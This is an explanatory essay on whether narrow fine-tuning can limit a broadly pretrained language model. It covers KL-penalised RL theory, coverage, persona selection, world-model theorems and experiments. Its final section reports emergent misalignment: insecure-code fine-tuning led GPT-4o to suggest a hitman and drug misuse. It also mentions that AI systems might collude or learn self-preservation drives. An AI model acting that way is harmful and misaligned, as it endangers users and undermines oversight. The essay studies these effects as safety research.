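# Can a narrow training environment limit an AI that was pretrained on broad data?

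## The idea of limiting an AI by limiting its training environment

One proposed way to limit an AI system is to train it narrowly. A developer who wants a system for a single job trains it only on that job, expecting that it will never learn to act flexibly anywhere else. The idea is attractive for AI safety because a system that can plan and act across the whole range of human activity has many more ways to do harm, and to evade the people in charge of it, than one that can only play chess. The proposal is easy to understand for a system trained from scratch. But most of today's systems start from a language model, which was trained on a large part of what people have written before any narrow training begins, so it is much less clear what narrow training limits in them.

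Composer 2, a coding assistant from the software company Cursor, is a good example. Federico Cassano, who led the research on it, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that "We care about only one task", meaning software engineering inside Cursor's own product. When Cursor trained Composer 2 by reward, every task was a coding task. But according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose language model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Whether Composer 2 is a narrow system or a general system with a narrow job depends on how the coding stage changed what the model had already learned.

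### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in stages, each starting where the previous one stopped. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents these stages for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The network learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but does not consistently answer questions or follow instructions.

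Fine-tuning is any training that adjusts the model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Narrow training means fine-tuning of either kind on one task, domain or environment.

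An environment is the set of tasks, observations, actions and rewards in which reinforcement learning takes place. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug. The task is to make the failing tests pass, the actions are commands for reading and changing files, and the grader runs the tests. Other environments imitate a holiday-rental website or a spreadsheet program. A model learns from an environment only if some of its attempts go better than others, so several interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. What a model can learn through reinforcement learning therefore depends on what it can already do.

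Composer 2's training environment closely copied a working session in Cursor. The model received a developer's request and could read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase or the web. It chose each action based on the request and the results so far. At the end, it was rewarded for code that was correct, concise and well engineered, with extra rewards for things like clear communication. Before this training, Cursor had continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, then done a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson says the original model accounts for only about a quarter of the total computing power, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Most of the computing power therefore went into Cursor's narrower training.

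Other companies work the same way. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by training Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning. Cognition calls Kimi K3 its "base model", but it had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on coding, so it is not a base model in the strict sense above. This loose usage is common, and it matters for the evidence because a model that has already been fine-tuned may respond differently to further fine-tuning.

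### The argument for narrow environments

The case for narrow environments comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system learns to act flexibly across many situations only if its training demands it, that is, only if nothing simpler would earn the reward.
2. In a narrow environment, something simpler does earn the reward.
3. So training in a narrow environment yields a limited system.

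In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave Filan a reason to think that a system becomes flexible only when its training forces it to. In a narrow domain, a system can memorise rules of thumb, or its weights can store all the information the job requires. Memorising stops working when environments vary widely, when tasks take a long time, or when there is little data to learn from. The system then needs a way to do more with less information, which is roughly what Ngo means by general intelligence.

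Ngo had drawn a related distinction in a 2020 report, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, between two routes to capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task, much as engineers had to design a particular device for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them, by using what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example of generalisation was the early GPT language models, which learned to predict the next word and then turned out to do well at other language tasks. A chess engine belongs to the task-based approach. Composer 2 combines the two, because Cursor took a model produced by the generalisation-based approach and trained it for a task.

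It is also doubtful that coding is a narrow environment in the sense that matters for the argument. Its subject is narrow, but it looks rather broad by Ngo's other criteria. In the test set that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median request is only 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. One example consists of a terse bug report, some code and a set of logs full of irrelevant warnings, and the fault is in a different tool. Memorised rules won't help a system much with a problem like that. It has to explore, guess, check the guess and try again, and those habits might well be useful outside programming.

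At least one prominent safety proposal leaves room for narrowness as a safeguard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues mainly for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but it also considers how to make AI agents, which act in pursuit of goals, tolerably safe. It describes three pillars of agency: affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness, and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). The paper argues that a system needs all three to threaten human control, and that removing one would therefore deal with most of the risk.

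Bengio and colleagues propose narrow training as a way to weaken the intelligence pillar. Developers could train an agent on a limited dataset for a specific task, or distil it from a generalist model by training it on the generalist's outputs. They could then restrict its actions to the same domain, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and have the Scientist AI check whether a proposed action might cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say that such agents "might be operated safely" if their limitations make the danger small enough, but that risks would remain and narrow systems might collude with one another.

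The paper's examples are self-driving cars and specialised medical and scientific systems. The passage doesn't cover fine-tuning, which starts with a model that already has the knowledge a limited dataset would have kept out. Other parts of the paper suggest reasons to doubt that the idea carries over. The paper notes that even a language model with no fine-tuning can serve as an agent if someone writes a goal into its prompt and builds software to act on its outputs. It also favours training its own long-term design from scratch over fine-tuning an existing model, partly to avoid tendencies that come from imitating people.

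### The objection from pretraining

A narrow training environment is supposed to limit a system by never giving it occasion to learn anything else, but a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal else. The best-known form of this objection is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collect the usual support for it: a thousand examples can make a base model good at following instructions, changing under one per cent of the parameters is often enough, and sometimes a careful prompt works without any training. They also report the critics' main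 complaint, which is that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of further training. If the model already had the ability, one would expect the gains to stop sooner.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of later training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied. It bases this on an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples raised a model's reasoning to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The natural explanation is that the ability was already in the weights. But the experiment can only show that an ability was easy to bring out in one model, for one kind of problem, and not that longer training never adds anything.

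 It also leaves open whether narrow training can take abilities away, which is what the proposal needs.

Broad training before reinforcement learning now includes examples of action as well as written knowledge. The K2 Team adds records of agents at work to its training data in a middle stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Barber and Denain describe developers reusing successful attempts from reinforcement-learning environments in the same way. A company that trains such a model in a single environment starts with one that has already been trained to imitate many examples of competent action.

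*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends this concern from abilities to motives. The paper's hypothesis is that unwanted goals can arise when a model learns to imitate human writing, because it plausibly also learns to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Later training that rewards answers for their effect on human evaluators would make this worse. If the hypothesis is right, a model may enter its narrow environment with tendencies that did not come from that environment.

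Cassano's reasons for specialising Composer 2 suggest that narrow training could limit a broadly pretrained model. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with a fixed capacity, and describes the aim as giving all of that space to one task. If heavy training on code overwrote what the model had stored during pretraining, the model would become narrower. But this explains the aim of the design and doesn't measure what the model lost. Cassano also says that the extra pretraining included web data and general world knowledge, so Cursor was not trying to limit the model to code.

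### What narrow training could limit, and how firmly

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "limit", which can apply to at least three things. The first is knowledge and skill, such as whether Composer 2 can still explain a tax rule or plan a chemical synthesis. The second is disposition, which is how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Disposition includes whether the model flatters its user, cheats on tests, or keeps to a persona (a consistent character, such as the default helpful assistant). The third is agentic competence, which is success at tasks that take many steps of acting, observing and correcting. The hard test is whether the model succeeds in a held-out environment, one that developers use for testing but not for training.

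An AI's knowledge, agentic competence and tendencies can vary independently. A model may know everything about booking flights and still fail to book one because it loses track of what it has done by the twentieth step. It may also be able to write malware but have no tendency to do so. The argument for narrow environments is mainly about agentic competence, since a narrow environment doesn't require flexible action. The objection from pretraining is most convincing about knowledge, so the argument and the objection could both be largely correct.

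A limit on any of these targets can also be more or less firm. The limit on an ability is firmest when the ability is absent, so that the model cannot do the thing however anyone asks. It is weaker when the ability is present but takes data, expertise or computing power to bring out. It is weakest when the model just doesn't show the ability by default, and a different prompt or a few more tries would reveal it. An ability that a model has but rarely shows is called a latent ability, and bringing it out by prompting, repeated sampling or light training is called elicitation. Firmness matters a lot for safety because a limit that disappears when a request is reworded doesn't protect anyone from a determined user, though it may still prevent accidents.

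Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a way of putting a number on the cost. They define the complexity of a task, for someone who already has a given model, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the score to reach, θ the model's weights, and P a computer program that may use the model. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the weights, and its length in bits is the amount of information that has to be added to the model to reach δ on T. This scale fits the three cases fairly well. If a one-line prompt is enough, the model already had the ability but wasn't showing it. If the shortest program is about as long with the model as without it, the model contributes nothing and the ability is absent. Cases in between differ in how much information has to be added.

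The tasks were school mathematics, translation and instruction-following, and on some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. That supports the objection from pretraining. But the size of the program needed also depended heavily on later training. Models fresh from pretraining typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the best performance, and ordinary post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. If later training can so greatly reduce the size of the program needed for an ability, it is at least conceivable that training on one task increases the size needed for other abilities.

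The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. First, nobody can compute the true minimum, so researchers can only search for short programs and report the shortest they find. Finding a short program proves that the ability takes little to bring out, but a failed search proves very little, so the absence of an ability is by far the hardest limit to establish. Second, the measure ignores the work of producing the program. A small file of weight changes may have taken a skilled team weeks to make, but once they publish it, anyone can copy it in seconds.

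The evidence on narrow training is stronger for some of these combinations than for others. Repeated sampling on reasoning problems helps show whether a model has an ability at all. Tests in held-out environments give evidence about agentic competence, but a low score is ambiguous unless the researchers also tried to elicit better performance, because the agent may lack the competence or may only have needed a clearer prompt. Experiments on dispositions usually record what a model does by default, which can change even if what the model is able to do stays the same.

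## What theory predicts when a pretrained model is trained on one task

Theorists can describe fairly exactly how reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior on the training task, but they can say much less about its behavior elsewhere, which is where a narrow training environment is supposed to limit the model.

### The effect of reward on the trained task

Suppose a coding model receives a bug report. Before training, 90% of its answers explain the bug without fixing it, 9.9% contain a patch that fails the tests, and 0.1% contain a patch that works. The grader gives a reward of 1 for a working patch and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning should make working patches more common, and for one standard form of training we can calculate by how much.

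That form subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence) punishes the model for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities, and the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the old probability of an answer y, π(y) its new probability and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

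J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence. β sets how much the average reward must increase to justify moving the model a given distance.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so one adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

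r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and gathering everything that is the same for all answers into a constant Z, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, before its use on language models.

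In the bug example with β = 0.1, exp(1/0.1) is about 22,026, so working patches get a weight of 0.001 × 22,026, or about 22. Explanations and failing patches get a reward of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so their weights stay at 0.90 and 0.099. Dividing by the total of about 23 puts working patches at 96%, explanations at 3.9% and failing patches at 0.4%. Explanations are still about nine times as common as failing patches because both get the same reward.

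An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. A real language model gives every string of tokens some probability, but tiny probabilities behave in nearly the same way. If the probability of a working patch had started at one in ten million, the same training would have raised it to only 0.2%.

The developer can loosen this limit by lowering β. Halving it to 0.05 would raise the probability of the one-in-ten-million patches to 98%. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022) describe the old model as a prior that the reward updates. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the model hardly ever gave them before. But these results describe the optimum, which training may never reach.

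### The coverage condition

To learn from a working patch, the model first has to produce one. In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the group teaches the model nothing. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability

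1 − (1 − p)^8

With p = 0.001, about 0.8% of groups contain a success. A run of 1,000 problems would produce about eight such groups on average, and almost certainly at least one. With p = 0.0000001, the expected number is 0.0008, so a developer would have to repeat the whole run about 1,250 times to expect a single success. The two models would look the same in an ordinary test because both nearly always fail, but only the first is likely to produce successes it can learn from during the run.

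A base model's coverage is the probability it already gives to successful solutions. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes that pretraining makes later training effective mainly by supplying coverage. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many graded attempts to improve much on the base model. Experimental results are broadly consistent with these claims. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models with no coverage of a target behavior failed to learn it from an all-or-nothing reward.

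One success is usually not enough for reinforcement learning to teach a behavior. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning to make the switch. A run had a 50% chance of learning it when the starting model could expect about 35 groups with a successful switch, and a 10% chance with about 10 such groups. The model in the example above, with eight, would probably fail. The number 35 is specific to those puzzles and that training recipe, but the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems.

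For someone who hopes to limit a model, the coverage condition is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it depends on the training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that with eight times as much training, most runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Coverage can also change during training because, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out, the attempts come from the model being trained, not from the fixed base model. In the puzzle experiments, practice made a rare success several times more common in some runs, while in others training on the familiar tool made it even rarer.

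A model also does not need to have tried every particular action to learn it. In most runs where the model learned to switch tools, it learned to do so for all nine puzzle rules tested. In one run, the model had never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its tendency to switch on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The general skill it had practised on the other rules carried over to this one.

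Finally, developers can work around this condition. A grader that gives partial credit can score the attempts in a group differently even when none fully succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to succeed at all, because the training data supplies the right answers. A lack of coverage therefore limits what a model will learn on its own in an environment, but it is much weaker protection against a developer who tries to teach it something.

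### Prompts outside the training environment

The KL derivation treats each prompt separately, and the objective includes only the prompts in the training set. If every training prompt is a bug report, the objective doesn't constrain how the model answers a request for tax advice. *The Coverage Principle* also assumes, for simplicity, that pretraining and later training draw on the same prompts, so it doesn't cover narrow training, where the prompts differ.

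If a language model were a giant table with a separate row for every prompt, training on bug reports would leave the tax row alone. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing them to fix bugs better can change its tax advice too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove how this works in a simplified model. There the system picks a strategy z for a prompt, then writes an answer using it, and training cannot change the features by which the system represents the prompt. After training for a time t on prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability of using a strategy on an untrained prompt x′ is

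π_t(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The exponent c measures how much the features of the two prompts overlap. If a model is at first equally likely to search systematically or to guess from surface patterns, and training on one bug report raises systematic search to 90%, the odds of systematic search rise from 1:1 to 9:1. On a prompt with an overlap of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 3, the square root of nine, and systematic search rises to 75%. With no overlap, nothing changes. With an overlap of −0.5, systematic search falls to 25%.

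Whether the change helps depends on what the new prompt requires. Training on bugs improves tax advice if the question needs systematic search, but worsens it if the question calls for a quick guess. So nobody can tell from the training set alone whether narrow training will spread an ability or suppress it. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two moved in opposite directions on many other tasks.

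Under the formula, any finite amount of training multiplies a strategy's old probability by a positive number, so training can make the strategy rarer but can't eliminate it. In the terms used earlier, a suppressed ability is latent, not absent. Supervised fine-tuning can suppress more, at least in this simplified model. If it runs until it converges, it keeps only the strategies that the examples demonstrated, whereas reinforcement learning also favors other strategies that earn the reward. Real networks differ from the model in an important way, because fine-tuning can also change their features.

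### A Bayesian account of broad changes from narrow data

Shared parameters explain why narrow training can change behavior elsewhere, but not why it would produce one particular change. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In December 2025, they offered an explanation that treats fine-tuning as roughly a Bayesian choice between hypotheses about which persona the assistant has.

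In an invented example, the hypothesis "19th-century persona everywhere" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 before training, and "19th-century persona only for birds" has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the ordinary modern assistant. The modern assistant would use an archaic bird name one time in a hundred, while either 19th-century persona would always use one. Three training examples would then cut the odds of the modern assistant relative to either persona by a factor of a million. The actual dataset had 208 examples.

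Both remaining hypotheses predict the bird names equally well, so the names don't change the odds between the hypotheses. The broad persona started out 1,000 times more likely than the narrow one and remains so, so the model behaves as if it were the 19th century when someone asks about inventions.

Suppose the training data also includes modern answers to questions about other subjects, each 90 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis as under the broad one. After one such answer, the broad persona is still about 11 times as likely as the narrow one. Two answers together are 90 × 90 = 8,100 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis, which overcomes its thousandfold disadvantage and makes the narrow persona about eight times as likely as the broad one. A developer could therefore keep a quirk local by mixing in ordinary examples from other subjects, provided that the two hypotheses predict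 different answers. A correct answer to a sum would not help, because a Victorian would give it too. The number of examples needed in real training won't be exactly two, but the effect should be in the same direction.

This argument depends on the claim that the broad persona starts out more likely than the narrow one. Betley and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretraining data contain many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by people who turn Victorian only when the subject is birds. They also cite earlier experiments on bad medical advice, in which a model needed larger changes to its parameters to misbehave narrowly than to misbehave broadly for the same fit to the training data. If this is right, broad pretraining makes it harder to change a model's disposition narrowly, because the model has already learned so many characters it can adopt.

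In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to AI assistants in general. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. To guess the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this view explains.

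The Bayesian account came after the results it explains and does not predict new cases, as Betley and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can independently measure the prior probabilities, so if the model had stayed modern outside the subject of birds, one could have explained that by giving the narrow hypothesis a higher prior. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, where they put examples in a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Harmless biographical facts about Hitler led models to adopt the persona, but as many as 90 examples with archaic bird names produced essentially no shift. They call this failure consistent with the Bayesian account, because bird names may not point to a coherent character. Yet fine-tuning on bird names does produce a broad shift, so the account fits both outcomes and gives a developer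 little warning about the next dataset.

A more limited kind of prediction does seem to work. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured how often they did the same in others. The two rates are related by

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

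where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Roughly the same line often holds across different models and training settings. Once researchers have fitted it for, say, medical advice and home repairs, they can estimate how unsafe a new model's repair advice will be from its medical advice alone. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a model out of the fit and then predicted its results, the predictions were very good for flattery and only moderately good for unsafe advice. Someone still has to measure each pair of domains first, so the method estimates the size of a known side effect and can't reveal an unknown one.

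### World models and the ability to act

The Bayesian account is about dispositions. The most relevant theorem for agentic competence is in *General agents contain world models*, where Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent could pursue many different goals without learning how its environment works.

The result applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other and the rules never change. The agent must always make the same choice in the same circumstances. It must also be competent at a wide range of goals, meaning that its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences.

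Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can reconstruct a model of its environment from them. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstructed estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. Agents that succeed at longer goals must have learned more accurate models.

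The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for 100 presses: having the door open at most r times, or having it open more than r times. A competent agent picks the second goal when r is small and the first when r is large. It switches near r = 30, which reveals that the probability is about 30%. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

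Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. This makes part of Ngo's argument for narrow environments more precise. Rules of thumb can be enough for short tasks, but not for reliable success at many long ones.

The theorem shows that competence requires a world model, but not that a world model is enough for competence. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a world model could still fall short of their standard of competence because it makes errors in planning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that agents in simple grid worlds often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than they acted on them. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), the main source of error for every strong system on the agent benchmark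 was failure to act on what it knew.

So a narrow training environment could still limit a model that was pretrained on broad data, but the gap may not be hard to close. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can in principle support good plans for any well-defined goal, with no further experience of the task. If training in one environment taught a model general habits of planning and correcting its mistakes, the model could apply them to everything it learned in pretraining. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers new goals in a familiar environment, not changes to the environment itself. They argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect.

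## Experiments with narrow sets of training examples

The most direct way to measure how much narrow training changes a model's behavior elsewhere is to fine-tune it on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one kind and then test it on something else. An early experiment of this kind tested an ability, following instructions, while most later ones tested dispositions.

### Single-task training and instruction following

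A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe may respond with a request for a cake recipe, because it treats the prompt as a pattern to continue. Developers usually correct this with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on varied pairs of requests and answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned copies of two small base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on a single task each. The tasks were writing a poem for a given title, solving grade-school mathematics problems, writing short Python programs, writing recipes, and producing the moves of a chess game from the two players' ratings. They then gave every copy general requests, such as explaining how the US states got their names.

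The poetry copy gave a plain prose answer about the states rather than a poem or nonsense, and most of the other copies also answered in plain prose. To measure how good such answers were, Hewitt and colleagues had an AI judge compare them with the answers of another copy that had gone through ordinary instruction tuning on 1,030 varied examples. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. In their experience, base models score in the low single digits, and models that give reasonable answers score above about 10%.

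| Training data | Number of examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The twin still won most of the comparisons, so single-task training is a poor way either to make an assistant or to prevent one. A developer who trained Llama-2-7B only on poems, expecting it to be useless for anything else, would have made it much more useful for other tasks than it was before. This result would be less surprising if the models had already seen instruction data in pretraining, which is increasingly common. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any such data, and it behaved much like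 Llama.

To find out where the general ability came from, the researchers ran a second experiment with the 1,030 varied examples. They deleted the requests, so the model never learned which answer belonged to which request. They call this response tuning. The resulting models won about 43% of comparisons with their instruction-tuned counterparts, which is close to parity.

The explanation seems to be that a base model can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to an answer to another, randomly chosen request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% of the time after instruction tuning.

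An invented example shows how a model can have this ability without showing it. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the base model gives the right recipe a probability of one in a million, a biography of Napoleon one in a billion, and a request for another recipe one in a thousand. The recipe is a thousand times more likely than the biography, but the model will almost never write either. If response tuning makes everything that looks like an answer 100,000 times more likely, the recipe rises to about 10% and the biography to only 0.01%. The recipe is now also more likely than the request for another recipe, even though response tuning never connected it with the word "tiramisu".

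Poems and sums are bad examples of how to answer most questions, though, so the single-task results need a further explanation. Hewitt and colleagues guessed that the difference between a base model and a rough assistant is very simple, so that many kinds of training produce it by accident. To test this they left the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and multiplied its output probabilities by those of a tiny program they had written by hand:

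p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program has three rules. The first makes the answer steadily more likely to end as it gets longer, and the second penalises any token that the answer already contains. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I", "We" and "should" less likely because the base model tended to use them in mistaken refusals.

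With all three rules the model won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than the best single-task copy of Llama. Removing any one of them cut this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules contains anything about cooking or geography, so whatever let the model explain the game of kickball was already in its weights. On the scale that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed, where an ability is cheap if a short program brings it out, a rough version of instruction following costs almost nothing. (Finding the program took more work than its length suggests, since the researchers adjusted the rules by trial on a separate set of questions.)

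Narrow training did affect the copies' answers, strongly on requests similar to the training task and less on requests that differed more from it. The copy trained on mathematics used the format of its training data when a request resembled a school mathematics problem. On most other requests it wrote an ordinary answer and then added four hash signs and a number, which is how every solution in its training data ended. The copy trained on recipes began its answer about state names with a hyphen, as if starting a list of ingredients.

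The exception was the copies trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Llama's did no better than the base model. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a very few moves. Fine-tuning can then make the model almost certain to begin with "1. e4" whatever the request, and more chess naturally follows. A poem can begin with almost any word, so training on poetry doesn't fix the first token in the same way.

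The limit in the chess result may be quite shallow. The researchers always took the most likely next token, so an answer that the model would have given one time in five would never have appeared. Later work also shows that such a limit can easily give way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model specialised in programming, on 6,000 coding examples. Afterwards it answered every question with code, including questions about dinner parties and boredom. When the researchers embedded each question in a request to build a small web application, the model gave its answers inside the program.

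It's not clear why this model wrote only code while Llama's Python copy answered general questions. This model was fine-tuned on 16 times as many examples, and it was already specialised in code before fine-tuning.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a developer who fine-tunes a model for one task should test it as if it were a general-purpose chatbot, and that advice still holds. Their experiment is somewhat dated, because developers who specialise a model today often start from one that already follows instructions, as Cursor did. It is more important for them to know what else a narrow set of examples changes.

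### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known answer comes from the same work by Betley and colleagues, first released in February 2025 and published in extended form in *Nature* in January 2026. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already gone through instruction tuning and safety training, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with code. None of the requests mentioned security, and each was followed by code with a security flaw and no comment or warning.

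As intended, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers never intended. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines to get woozy, and suggested a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

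The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm after a similar judge had removed incoherent ones. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not predict practical harm. But these limitations don't easily explain the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. The fine-tuned model also did markedly worse on two established tests, one of ethical choices in text adventures and one of repeating common falsehoods.

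More capable models showed more of the effect. The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, summarised in the *Nature* article, misalignment also increased with size in open models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, except in Google's Gemma family. If the trend continues, developers can't expect the side effects of narrow training to become more predictable as models improve.

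Three control experiments help to show what the model had picked up from the data:

- Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code in the same way, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Coding data in general was therefore not the cause.
- They trained others to comply with harmful requests. These models did comply, but they did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models usually did the reverse, still refusing explicit requests for harm while giving vicious advice to people who had asked for nothing of the kind.
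- They trained a third group on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. This group did not become broadly misaligned either.

The last control is the most informative because the model learned to write exactly the same programs in both cases, and only the reason for writing them differed. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intention that the training examples imply. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes one for a class. This fits the Bayesian account of fine-tuning as a choice between personas. It also means that nobody can judge whether a dataset is safe by reading only the responses and not the prompts.

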